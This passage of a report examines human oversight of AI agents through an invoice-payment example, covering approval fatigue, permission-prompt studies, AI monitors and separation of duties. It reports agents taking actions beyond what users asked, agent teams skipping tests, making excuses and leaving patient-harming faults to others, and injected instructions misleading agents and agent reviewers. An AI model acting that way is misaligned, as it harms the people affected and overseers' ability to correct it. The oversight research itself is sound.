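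Office workers seem to want a similar division. *A Framework of User Experience Principles for Human-AI Agent Interaction* (Paimann, Valarini and Juhl, 2026) reports on a survey and interviews conducted for the software company SAP. In the survey, 95% of respondents said that a person must always confirm a critical business decision before an agent takes it. Interviewees gave examples such as spending above a set limit, choosing a supplier and making decisions that affect employees. They did not want to manage every step.

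IMDA also advises that approval requests be short and make the risk clear. It says a person reviewing a plan may need to edit it instead of just accepting or rejecting it, and that the company can require a written reason for high-risk actions. If the approver can't be reached, IMDA says the system should refuse the action.

One of IMDA's case studies shows how the triggers can work in a product. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, reads files without asking but needs permission to edit them, and that permission expires at the end of the session. If a command resembles one the user has already allowed but looks suspicious, the agent can ask again. It also explains complicated commands in plain language. The case study describes the design but does not measure whether users make better decisions with it.

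### Five hundred hours or thirty-four

At three minutes each, approving all 10,000 invoices would take 500 hours a month, or the full working time of about three people. The company could instead have a person review only the invoices that its three automatic checks stop. If the checks miss faults independently, they stop about 99 of the 100 faulty invoices and about 580 good ones. Reviewing these roughly 680 invoices would take 34 hours.

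Now suppose that the reviewer waves through a fifth of the faulty invoices in that pile:

99 × 0.2 ≈ 20 faulty payments

The automatic checks missed fewer than one faulty invoice, so almost all the remaining losses come from the reviewer, and improving the checks would hardly help. If the checks share the blind spot described earlier, they stop only about 90 faulty invoices, and the company pays about 18 because of the reviewer and 10 because of the checks.

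Reviewing everything would not necessarily be safer. A person who examined all 10,000 invoices without automatic checks and missed a fifth of the faults would also let 20 through, after nearly 15 times as much work. The reviewer might well miss a larger share, because only one invoice in 100 would be faulty, compared with about one in seven in the flagged pile.

A reviewer who sees only flagged payments can't catch any fault that the checks missed. The company could avoid the 20 bad payments by refusing everything the checks flag, but about 580 honest bills would go unpaid. The reviewer's job is to find and approve those bills, and each approval risks releasing a bad one.

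A second reviewer, as in Article 14's rule for biometric matches, could check the roughly 600 invoices that the first approved. This would take another 30 hours. It would reduce the 20 faulty payments to 4, but only if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent. Two people who look at the same screen may miss the same things, and the second may check less carefully because the first has already approved the invoices.

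### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue is the habit of accepting requests without scrutiny after seeing too many of them. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that the agent is right, and it can affect a reviewer who has seen only one request. Sending fewer requests may reduce fatigue, but it won't correct automation bias.

Researchers knew about both problems long before AI agents, as the blog post *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) recounts. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave people to watch for failures. But people who rarely do a task lose the skill and awareness they need to take it over. In a 1999 flight simulation by Linda Skitka and colleagues, participants whose automated aid occasionally failed to warn them of a problem missed 41% of those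 problems, while participants without the aid missed 3%.

Skitka's result applies to the invoice company. A clerk who used to read every bill might have noticed that the chair delivery was ten short. Once the software flags suspicious invoices, the clerk may stop reading the rest, including the ones in the shared blind spot.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make Bainbridge's problem worse, because using them weakens the skills that oversight requires. Much of their evidence comes from chatbots and other kinds of automation, so it is less certain how quickly people who supervise agents lose these skills.

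### How people oversee agents in everyday use

Anthropic first reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had also written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

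A perfect reviewer of the invoice agent's drafts would approve 99% of them, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that people are careless. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, which shows that they are willing to say no. But a user may reject a plan because it would produce the wrong feature, so the figure isn't evidence that people are better at spotting danger in plans.

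Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, reposted by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), examined how users' habits change with experience. According to a summary by the wiki jc-aiwiki, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 or more. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for people who had used it for around ten sessions. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, although the median stayed at about 45 seconds.

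The encouraging interpretation is that experienced users supervise the agent instead of approving each action, and step in when something looks wrong. But they may interrupt more often just because they no longer get a prompt where they can say no. By default, the product then asked about every action, so some of the change may reflect people adjusting the settings to suit themselves. The study also can't show whether the interruptions came in time to prevent harm.

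*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found signs that people scrutinize AI agents' code changes less as they review more of them. The study covered 11,429 reviews by 400 people. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the agents' changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. They also wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so a general increase in leniency does not explain the result.

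Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they did not directly measure the code's quality. If the agents' code improved, even careful reviewers would have approved more and commented less.

Interviews suggest that some people reduce their scrutiny deliberately. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they watched the agent more or less closely depending on risk, complexity, trust and time pressure. Several skipped the agent's written reasoning because there was too much of it. One said that following it closely would make them "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it.

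### Experiments with known faults

Anthropic measured oversight more directly by checking whether 1,053 paid professional testers would refuse a clearly dangerous command. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed this command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, since about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session.

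In this test, auto mode's AI checker blocked 937 commands. People refused only 6 of the 116 it allowed, so using both would have blocked only 943. However, the testers were in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, and someone looking after a company's live database might read commands more carefully. Anthropic was also comparing people with its own product.

People did better in a shorter test with everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of email and travel. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group reviewed every action. A second reviewed only the actions an AI model escalated. A third wrote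 rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Total time | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
| AI model escalates some actions | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| Person writes rules in advance | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 39.6% |

The rules did little because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 they wrote, which postponed the decision. When prompted, they usually approved the action. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133. Participants felt equally in control in all three groups.

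Some of the excessive actions were harmless, and a sensible person might welcome them. For example, most people in every group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also assigned some later participants only to the rule-writing group, which makes the comparison less reliable than a fully randomised one. Participants who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each. At that pace, the invoice reviewer could clear the month's 680 flagged bills in an hour and a half instead of 34 hours, but would hardly have time to open the purchase orders.

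Faults that produce no warning are harder to catch. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the visible checks but broke a less obvious requirement. Although the programmers knew the checks covered only basic functions, they fixed the fault in just 28 of 71 cases (39%). Advanced programmers did better than beginners.

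Programmers' confidence was almost useless for telling who had missed something. In 79% of the failures, the programmer rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where programmers fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes where they did not, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They caught the hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

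Supervision can protect people as well. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested web pages with manipulative designs, such as preselected options that benefit the seller. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent. But they focused on the agent's chosen path and noticed less of the rest of the page. Many also struggled to follow its plan and its actions at once.

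Given these results, the assumption that the invoice reviewer catches four faults in five looks optimistic. At the miss rate in Yan's first group, the company would pay about 40 of the 99 faulty invoices the software flagged, and at the miss rate in Anthropic's test, about 86. A clerk who knows the suppliers and sees why the software flagged each invoice should do better, but none of these experiments tested that.

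### Ben Green's critique of oversight laws

A law that requires human oversight may give false reassurance if people often fail at it. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, made this argument in 2022 after reviewing 41 policies on human oversight and concluding that people are generally unable to do what the policies ask. Requiring oversight can therefore make a flawed system look acceptable and shift the blame for its mistakes from the agency that chose it to the employee who approved them.

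Green wanted an agency to show that using an algorithm was appropriate and to produce evidence that its planned oversight would work, rather than simply remove the person. The public would then have a chance to review the decision. For the invoice company, this would mean testing its reviewer on faulty bills before relying on the 34-hour plan.

Article 14 partly addresses this criticism because it requires effective oversight and mentions automation bias. But it doesn't specify how many errors an overseer must catch, so a provider could supply a clear display and a stop button without anyone learning whether the overseer notices mistakes.

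The experiments support Green's demand for evidence more than a general claim that people can't oversee machines. People blocked over half of the excessive actions in Yan's first group but few of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. A person may also be able to do things the checks cannot, such as phone a supplier, and can answer for the decision afterwards.

### Asking less often and reviewing plans

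The most common response to approval fatigue is to ask people about fewer, better-chosen actions. Anthropic's figures give this some support, because testers did worse as prompts accumulated. In a more direct test, Yan's second group saw all seven excessive actions but only three others, and still blocked slightly less than the group that saw everything. Fewer prompts did not make people more careful, at least in a session too short to tire anyone much.

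Standing rules save people's attention only if they decide cases without asking anyone. In Yan's experiment, the "never" rules blocked 31 excessive actions without human review, while the "ask" rules passed 199 to people, who approved two-thirds. The invoice company should therefore set its gate to refuse any bill it would never want to pay, such as a second one with the same number from the same supplier, and ask a person only when that person has information the software lacks.

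Anthropic has handed most of these decisions to its AI checker. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who uses each mode and for what.

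People can also review the agent's plan instead of each step. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four oversight strategies with 48 people on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not help people as much with correcting a problematic action once it had appeared.

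Plan review therefore seems better at preventing problems than at catching them, and it depends on the agent following the plan. Mitchell and colleagues note that experienced developers tend to treat a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do. A manager who approves a plan to "pay this week's matched invoices" has not seen the account numbers, so the gate still has to check every payment.

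### Measuring the reviewers

A company can test how well its reviewers catch faults by planting some, as Anthropic did. The invoice company might add 50 invented faulty bills to the flagged pile each month, with the payment service set to discard them. Reviewing them would take two and a half hours. If the reviewer approved 10, the estimated miss rate would be 20%, though the true rate could plausibly be between about 11% and 33%. Several months of results would narrow the range.

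Planted faults might also improve attention if reviewers see their results. Dissanayake and colleagues showed programmers their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden faults the programmers fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Every participant received this feedback, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement.

IMDA recommends two easier measures: how often reviewers reject or change an agent's action, and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may indicate rubber-stamping, but it may also mean that the agent rarely makes mistakes. A slow response doesn't necessarily mean a careful review. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median time between proposing a change and reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because changes waited longer in the queue, while comments declined. The company should therefore measure how long the reviewer has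 the invoice open, and look more closely when that time is unusually short.

Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation too, and suggest training people to recognise fatigue and having them practise the underlying work to keep their skills. These proposals are sensible, but neither paper tests them on people who oversee agents.

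### Help from AI for the reviewer

AI can help a reviewer by summarising what an agent did or pointing to the parts that matter. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Microsoft researchers Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of doing this in three studies with 12 people each. In the first, participants used an existing display that listed the agent's steps. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to an online pizza order. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

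The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The study had so few participants that a modest improvement in accuracy could have gone undetected, but it still gives reason not to judge a review screen by how quickly or confidently people use it.

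A more selective approach is to have a second model look for choices the agent made without telling the user, such as an assumption about an unclear instruction, and point to the evidence. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a benchmark that measures whether such monitors find the right choices and evidence. It does not measure whether people make better decisions with their help.

Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers readily dealt with faults when a failed check pointed them out, which gives some reason for optimism. A warning that says "the account number differs from the register" could help the invoice reviewer in a similar way. However, the reviewer may then take the absence of a warning as a reason to approve, as Skitka's participants did.

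### Widening autonomy on a record of performance

Under graduated autonomy, an agent starts with tight limits and gains freedom as it builds a good record. The invoice company could have a person approve every payment for the first month, then only those above $500, then only those above $5,000. IMDA recommends rolling agents out gradually, and a prescribing pilot in Utah reduces doctors' review in stages. Many Claude Code users seem to do something similar informally when they switch to automatic approval.

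A short record without errors is weak evidence that the agent is reliable. If the agent makes 300 payments without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 payments without an error. Even a 0.1% error rate could be costly for large payments, so the company may never want to remove approval for those.

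When the company judges the agent's record, it should count only payments that it has checked against the goods and the bank statement. If a tired reviewer approved all 3,000 payments, the approvals would show only that nobody objected. The company should also keep a separate record for each kind of work, because an agent that correctly pays small bills from regular suppliers may still fail on a large bill from a new supplier, or on a bill that an attacker has altered.

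Graduated autonomy is the least tested of these responses. Evidence from Claude Code shows that people give an agent more freedom as they gain experience, but it doesn't establish whether they do so at the right time or whether this reduces harmful actions. Until someone tests it, a cautious company would make each extension easy to reverse and return to tighter limits after a serious error or a change of model.

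## Where the principles conflict

Following one of the four principles sometimes weakens another. For example, splitting the steps of a payment among several agents makes theft harder but also makes mistakes harder to trace. Designers can ease most of these conflicts, but they usually have to add staff, accept delays or widen access to data.

### Divided work and the untraceable error

Separation of duties conflicts with human oversight because it gives each party a small part of a task, while oversight needs somebody who understands the whole. For example, no agent saw the whole case in the untraceable payment error described in the joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. The guidance adds that interactions between the agents can hide how a decision was made, and the organisation may then struggle to assign responsibility or show that it followed the rules.

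At the invoice company, a supplier might attach an old $9,000 quote to its $6,000 bill. A reading agent reports the total as $9,000, a planning agent passes it on, and a third agent drafts the payment as instructed. Only someone who compares the draft with the bill will notice the error.

The problem grows with the number of agents. Reid and colleagues point out that more agents mean more actions and messages, and that a reviewer has to follow how the agents affect one another. Four agents that can all contact each other have six possible channels between them, and eight have 28.

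The agencies recommend policies that specify who owns the risk and who is accountable for errors. A joint log of the agents' exchanges makes errors easier to trace, but anyone who reads it can see all the information the company had kept separate. The log also doesn't ensure that anyone watches for problems while the agents are working.

### Teams of agents that leave problems to others

People tend to do less when others could act instead, which psychologists call "diffusion of responsibility". *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in AI agents.

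In one task, agents built software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were instructed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. Since 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, for an average cost of at least $1,445 ((27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100). The agents could not meet both goals, so the test showed which one they would give up.

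Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team in which a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. Every agent in a team ran on the same model. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases the software caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, but 5 points or less for the two least capable.

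More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to attract views while avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview's gap on this task was 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 points for the other models. A company therefore can't use tests of a single agent to predict how a team of agents will behave.

Srinivasan and colleagues used an AI model to identify differences in the agents' behaviour from the transcripts. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, and so less likely to discover that it would harm patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it, and some agents made excuses or left the problem to another agent. Adjusting statistically for testing, discovery and attempted repairs reduced the single agent's average advantage from 24 points to 4. These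 behaviours explained the gap less well in the recommender task.

Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coding agent that it was responsible for safety, or requiring agents to escalate concerns to the manager, did not reliably help either. Naming one coding agent as safety lead, with permission to change any file, raised the average share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points, although the effect varied between models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager agent, and raised the share by 32 percentage points.

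All the models came from Anthropic, and every agent was cooperative. The experiment shows that a lead can help well-meaning agents, but it didn't test what happens if an attacker hijacks the lead.

### Whether a named lead undoes the separation

A mathematical result gives reason to expect that dividing power will conflict with making one party responsible. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) count someone as responsible for an outcome if they could have prevented it whatever the others did. Responsibility is diffused if two or more parties meet this test for the same outcome. They consider decisions that people make in turn, each knowing what the others have done, and prove that two parties can rule out diffusion only if one of them is a "dictator", who can bring about any outcome alone. With more than two parties, the group must in effect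 choose one to make the final decision alone.

Separation of duties can leave nobody responsible for a bad outcome, if being responsible means that you could have prevented it on your own. When one employee drafts payments and another approves them, either can stop a fraudulent payment, so both are responsible if one goes out. But neither can guarantee that a supplier gets paid, so nobody is responsible if the first employee never drafts a legitimate payment. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that, for yes-or-no decisions of this kind, only an "elected dictatorship" avoids such gaps.

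Separation of duties always involves some shared responsibility, but a company can still give one person the job of checking for problems. Being able to prevent a bad payment is different from having a duty to look for one, and the person with that duty doesn't need the power to make payments.

The safety lead in the sepsis task undid the separation of duties because it could change any agent's work without approval. Srinivasan and colleagues also tried a more independent arrangement for agents writing consulting proposals, in which an ethics lead sat outside the normal chain of delegation but had authority over the team. With Claude Opus 4.1, an AI judge gave these teams higher ethics scores than a single agent. Most of the other models had smaller gaps to begin with.

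The invoice company could appoint a payments lead who can see every case from start to finish and hold any payment, but cannot draft or release one. This would keep the duties separate, but it is largely untested. The closest arrangement in the sepsis task used reviewers who could only send work back, and it did not reliably help. That may be because they reviewed one part at a time, so the payments lead should follow some complete cases from the supplier's email to the bank statement.

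The lead must also have enough time and authority. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes a concern, from an analysis of Article 14, that a human overseer may become a "liability sponge" who is blamed for failures they could not realistically have prevented.

### When an overseer edits the action

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes between a gate and a switch. A gate is a required human contribution, such as an approval that every payment needs before it can go out. A switch lets a person intervene in a process that otherwise runs by itself. Overseers who use the switch to change an outcome become one of the causes of that outcome.

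Suppose a manager finds that only 30 of the 40 chairs arrived and changes the draft payment from $6,000 to $4,500. She is now the maker of that payment. If she can also release it, one person has set the amount and approved it, and a dishonest manager could use false corrections to steal.

The company can treat any edit as a new draft that cancels earlier approvals and needs a different approver. The code-hosting company GitHub does something similar with its AI reviewer, Copilot. According to *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), if someone adds to a proposed code change after Copilot approves it, GitHub dismisses the approval, as it would a human reviewer's.

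Another review takes more time, and people may ignore small mistakes to avoid it. The company could let the policy gate recheck edits that only lower the amount and have someone review a sample afterwards. Having the manager reject the draft and tell the agent what to write would not solve the problem, because she would still have chosen the amount.

Sometimes the person doing the work is the only practical overseer. Baum and Laux suggest having someone independent review overall patterns or check that the person followed the rules. They also suggest showing the person where their judgement differs from an independent benchmark. Both measures reduce the conflict but don't remove it.

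### When users approve their own agents' requests

An employee might ask an agent to prepare a $900 expense claim, then approve the claim themselves. The log shows an agent as the maker and a person as the checker, even though the same employee requested and approved the claim. The approval confirms that the employee wants the money, but it isn't an independent check that the claim is valid.

In a project that requires approvals, GitHub does not count an approval from the user who asked Copilot to write the change. Another reviewer must approve the change before it can become part of the project, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. A programmer working alone could not meet this requirement without finding somebody else.

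The rule would be excessive for someone whose agent buys them a train ticket with their own money, because no one else needs protection from that decision. The user's approval is not enough when the action affects other people. As *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out, access to a shared calendar doesn't give someone the authority to cancel another person's meeting. Payments at the invoice company use the company's money, so an employee who asks for one should never be its only approver.

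### Different rules for starting and stopping

The power to override controls also conflicts with separation of duties. A manager who can force a payment past the policy gate and the second approver holds all the authority that the company had divided. The power to stop payments is much less dangerous, because nobody can steal money by stopping a payment.

Suppose two approvers each pass 10% of bad actions and 90% of good ones, and their mistakes are independent. If both must approve, they pass 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of bad actions and 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of good ones. Now suppose two observers each independently notice a danger 70% of the time. If either can stop the agent, the stop fails only when both miss the danger, so it works 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91% of the time. If both must agree, it works only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time.

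| | Either person is enough | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions approved | 19% | 1% |
| Good actions approved | 99% | 81% |
| Dangers stopped | 91% | 49% |

The underlying analysis comes from an economics paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986). People sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and how an organisation combines their judgements affects which of these errors it makes.

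Requiring approvers to agree also holds up more good invoices. If 100 of the invoice company's 10,000 monthly invoices are faulty, a single approver with these error rates pays 10 faulty invoices and holds 990 good ones. Adding a second approver cuts the faulty payments to 1 but raises the number of good invoices held to 1,881. That is 99 more good invoices held for each additional faulty one stopped.

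If each held invoice costs $20 to sort out, preventing one faulty payment costs $1,980, plus the second approver's time. The second approval could be worthwhile for a $6,000 bill but not for a $60 one. Sah and Stiglitz's *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) analyses how the benefits of further evaluation compare with its cost.

Letting either observer stop the agent also causes more false stops. If each observer independently stops 5% of harmless runs by mistake, together they stop 9.75%, compared with 0.25% if both must agree. The higher rate is usually acceptable because a false stop causes a delay, whereas the company may never recover a stolen payment. However, an attacker who takes over one observer's account could halt all payments.

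The company could let any one person pause the agent but require two people to restart it, because restarting allows payments to go out again. The rule would need to change where a sudden stop is dangerous, as with an agent that controls medical equipment. Pausing that agent should put the equipment into a safe state instead of just cutting it off.

### When there are too few people

Two people can't perform three duties if each duty needs a different person. In *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems*, Wang and Li study the general question of whether a given set of people can complete a task without breaking the rules about who may do what. They call this the workflow satisfiability problem.

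Assigning staff to separated duties is closely related to colouring a diagram. Each duty is a dot, each person is a colour, and a line joins any two duties that need different people. The staff can complete the task only if every dot can be coloured without a line joining two dots of the same colour. If preparing, approving and recording a payment all need different people, the three dots form a triangle. Two colours aren't enough, because the third dot will always match one of the others.

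Real rules can make the problem harder to spot. In Wang and Li's example, a university submits a research grant proposal in five steps. One person must prepare the proposal, another write the budget, a third check compliance with regulations, and a fourth review the accounts and submit the proposal. The budget clerk must come from the same department as the researcher, and the reviewers must have no conflict of interest with the researcher. A university with thousands of employees could still be unable to submit a proposal if a department's only budget clerk is away.

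In *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems* (2017), dos Santos and Ranise warn that enforcing separation of duties can make it impossible to finish some work. Before adopting such a rule, companies should check that the work can still be finished. No known method can check every large case quickly, but software can do it efficiently when there are few steps and the rules only require the same person or different people for certain steps.

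A company also has to plan for absences. If everyone is qualified for all three duties, it needs four people to keep working when one is away, but if only one person is authorised to approve payments, extra clerks won't help when that person is away. Wang and Li distinguish between people who are absent from the start, people who leave partway through and do not return, and people who come and go. The last two are harder to check for because the company has to consider what could happen at every step.

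Recording is the safest duty to hand over to software. If an automatic logging service records the payments, two people can handle the remaining duties, preparation and approval. Neither should be able to alter the log, so an outside bookkeeper or service provider would have to manage it.

Letting an AI agent fill in as an approver is riskier. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that having one agent act and another review gives weaker protection than using two people. Two agents share blind spots, and the same malicious input may manipulate both.

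Some products already allow this. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot's approval of a code change count towards a project's required approvals, though this is off by default. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to changes written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. Administrators who use both should make sure Copilot's approval never counts towards approving changes written by its own agent.

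The invoice company could let an agent stand in for an absent approver on small, routine bills if:

- the agent gets the important facts from the company's records, not from the maker;
- neither the maker nor the maker's agent can change its instructions;
- the company can afford to lose the total amount it may approve;
- a person reviews its decisions soon afterwards.

A $200 cleaning bill from a regular supplier might qualify. A $6,000 bill or a changed bank account should wait for a person.

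### More checks and less attention

A new automatic check can make payments less safe if it distracts the person reviewing the invoices that the checks stop. Suppose the invoice company's three checks fail independently. Together they miss 0.8 of the 100 faulty invoices a month, and the reviewer approves 20% of the faulty invoices the checks stop. A fourth check of the same quality would reduce the number missed to 0.16, but it would also stop nearly 190 more good invoices, which would take over nine hours to review.

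Before the fourth check, the company pays about 20.6 faulty invoices a month (0.8 + 0.2 × 99.2). With it, the company pays slightly fewer if the reviewer's miss rate stays at 20%. But if the extra work makes the reviewer slightly less attentive and the miss rate rises above 20.5%, the company pays more faulty invoices than before.

A different kind of check can justify more of the reviewer's time. In the earlier example of ten faulty invoices in a shared blind spot, an independent check could catch about half. The reviewer's miss rate could then rise to about 24% before the company was worse off, assuming the reviewer is no worse at recognising the newly caught faults.

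A team that judges a new check only by the faults it flags will overlook the burden it puts on the reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues observe that developers mostly measure agents by speed, accuracy and how much work they complete, and treat human oversight as a separate matter.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that if an agent asks for approval less often, a request may arrive only after an irreversible step. Nobody has yet established the right balance between this risk and approval fatigue. The wording of requests also matters, because someone who sees only "Allow this action?" may not realise what authority they are delegating to the agent.

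*When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends grouping low-risk actions for review and pausing before the first change with serious consequences. The approval request should show exactly what the change would do and what alternatives remain. For example, the invoice company could ask a manager to review 40 small bills together, but show her a changed bank account separately, with the old and new account numbers side by side. Grouping demands less of the manager's attention, but may make it harder for her to notice one bad bill among 39 good ones.

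The company could also limit the reviewer's hours. Once the reviewer reached that limit, anyone adding a check would have to remove another or let the new one refuse payments without human review. Automatic refusals would shift part of the work to suppliers, some of whom would have to dispute mistaken ones.

### Monitoring against privacy and least privilege

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend monitoring all of an agent's operations, including its internal processes, not only its inputs and outputs. They also warn that agent systems are attractive targets because they bring together users' requests, company data and access keys. A log that copies all this information creates another target.

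Monitoring also conflicts with least privilege. The invoice agent may need to see only one supplier's documents at a time, but a monitor that watches every agent can see all the documents they handle, which may include an employee's medical expenses or the terms of a confidential settlement. The agencies also recommend several independent monitoring systems that check one another, and each may need access to the same sensitive material.

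False alarms expose more information to reviewers. In the earlier example with a single monitor, reviewers would read the details of about 1,000 harmless runs a month. The second automatic check cut that number to about 50, which protected privacy as well as saving time.

The company can reduce the conflict in several ways:

- The logging service removes passwords and access keys before it writes an entry.
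- It stores sensitive documents separately and keeps only a fingerprint of each in the main log.
- The monitor can read the log and pause the agent, but it cannot make payments or change records.
- An investigator gets access to one case for a limited time, and the log records which documents the investigator opened.

These limits can slow an investigation or hide the cause of an error. If the logging service replaces the text of an email with a short summary, it may remove the injected instruction that misled the agent. Deleting records early can also destroy evidence. Anthropic did not discover one of its January incidents until August, by which time a company that deleted everything after 90 days would have lost the relevant records. The invoice company could keep brief entries for several years and full documents for one year, and keep records longer for any case under investigation.

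### Control against speed

Each of the four principles can slow an agent down. Separation of duties adds handoffs between parties, validation and human approval take time, and detailed logging can delay the next action.

GitHub has faced this choice with Copilot's coding agent. When the agent proposes a change, GitHub's automated workflows do not run until a person approves them, because the workflows may have access to secrets. Waiting for approval also delays test results for the agent's code, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). In March 2026, GitHub added a setting that lets administrators skip the approval if they accept the risks.

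Here the approval step delayed the tests, which are also a useful control. A project could avoid some of this delay by running tests in a sandbox that contains no secrets and requiring human approval only when a workflow needs sensitive access. This takes more work to set up, and some tests can't run without that access.

A company can also hold one action without stopping everything else. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends tracking dependencies between planned actions, so that the agent can continue with any that don't depend on the one awaiting approval. If one supplier in a batch of 50 payments has changed its bank account, the invoice agent can hold that payment and make the other 49. But if another bill names the same new account, the agent must hold that one too. If it misses the connection, it could pay a fraudster while a person is still investigating.

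Holding only the flagged invoices for review greatly shortens the average delay. If a person takes four hours to reach each of the month's 680 flagged invoices, the average delay across all 10,000 is about 16 minutes. If every invoice were held, the average would be four hours, and probably longer because more invoices would be waiting for review.

Speed can also improve safety, for example when an agent installs an urgent security update. But the six agencies advise organisations to put resilience, reversibility and limiting risk ahead of efficiency for now. This makes sense for the invoice company, because a late payment usually costs less than a stolen one.

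### An order of precedence for the invoice agent

The company needs to decide in advance which rule applies when two of them conflict. Otherwise, employees will make that decision under pressure, with a supplier demanding payment. One possible order is:

1. **Stops take priority.** Any authorised employee or the monitor can pause payments. Two people must agree to restart them.
2. **Nobody can switch off or edit the log.** This includes managers during an emergency.
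3. **The policy gate's refusals stand.** The gate rejects duplicate bills and any payment to an account that doesn't match the company's register.
4. **The maker cannot be the checker.** Anyone who requested, drafted or last changed a payment may not release it.
5. **A person decides flagged cases.** The payments lead can hold any payment but cannot release one.
6. **Access to documents is limited to the case.** Reviewers and investigators can see what they need for their decision, even if wider access would be more convenient.
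7. **Speed comes last.** A deadline can move an invoice up the queue but cannot remove a check. Unrelated payments continue.

When the manager reduces the chair payment to $4,500, the fourth rule requires someone else to release it. If no one is available until the next day, the company may lose a discount for prompt payment. It accepts that loss because a manager who could both change and release payments alone could cause much larger losses.

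Some delays are more serious. Suppose an electricity company will cut off the warehouse at 6 p.m. on Friday unless it receives an overdue payment of $4,000. The manager has asked the agent to draft the payment, and the only other approver is on a flight. An emergency override could let the manager release it, setting aside only the fourth rule:

- **Scope:** The override covers one named payment of up to $5,000. The recipient's account must already be in the register and must not have changed in the past 90 days.
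- **Authority:** A manager declares the emergency and gives a written reason. The agent cannot declare one.
- **Time limit:** The permission works once and expires after two hours.
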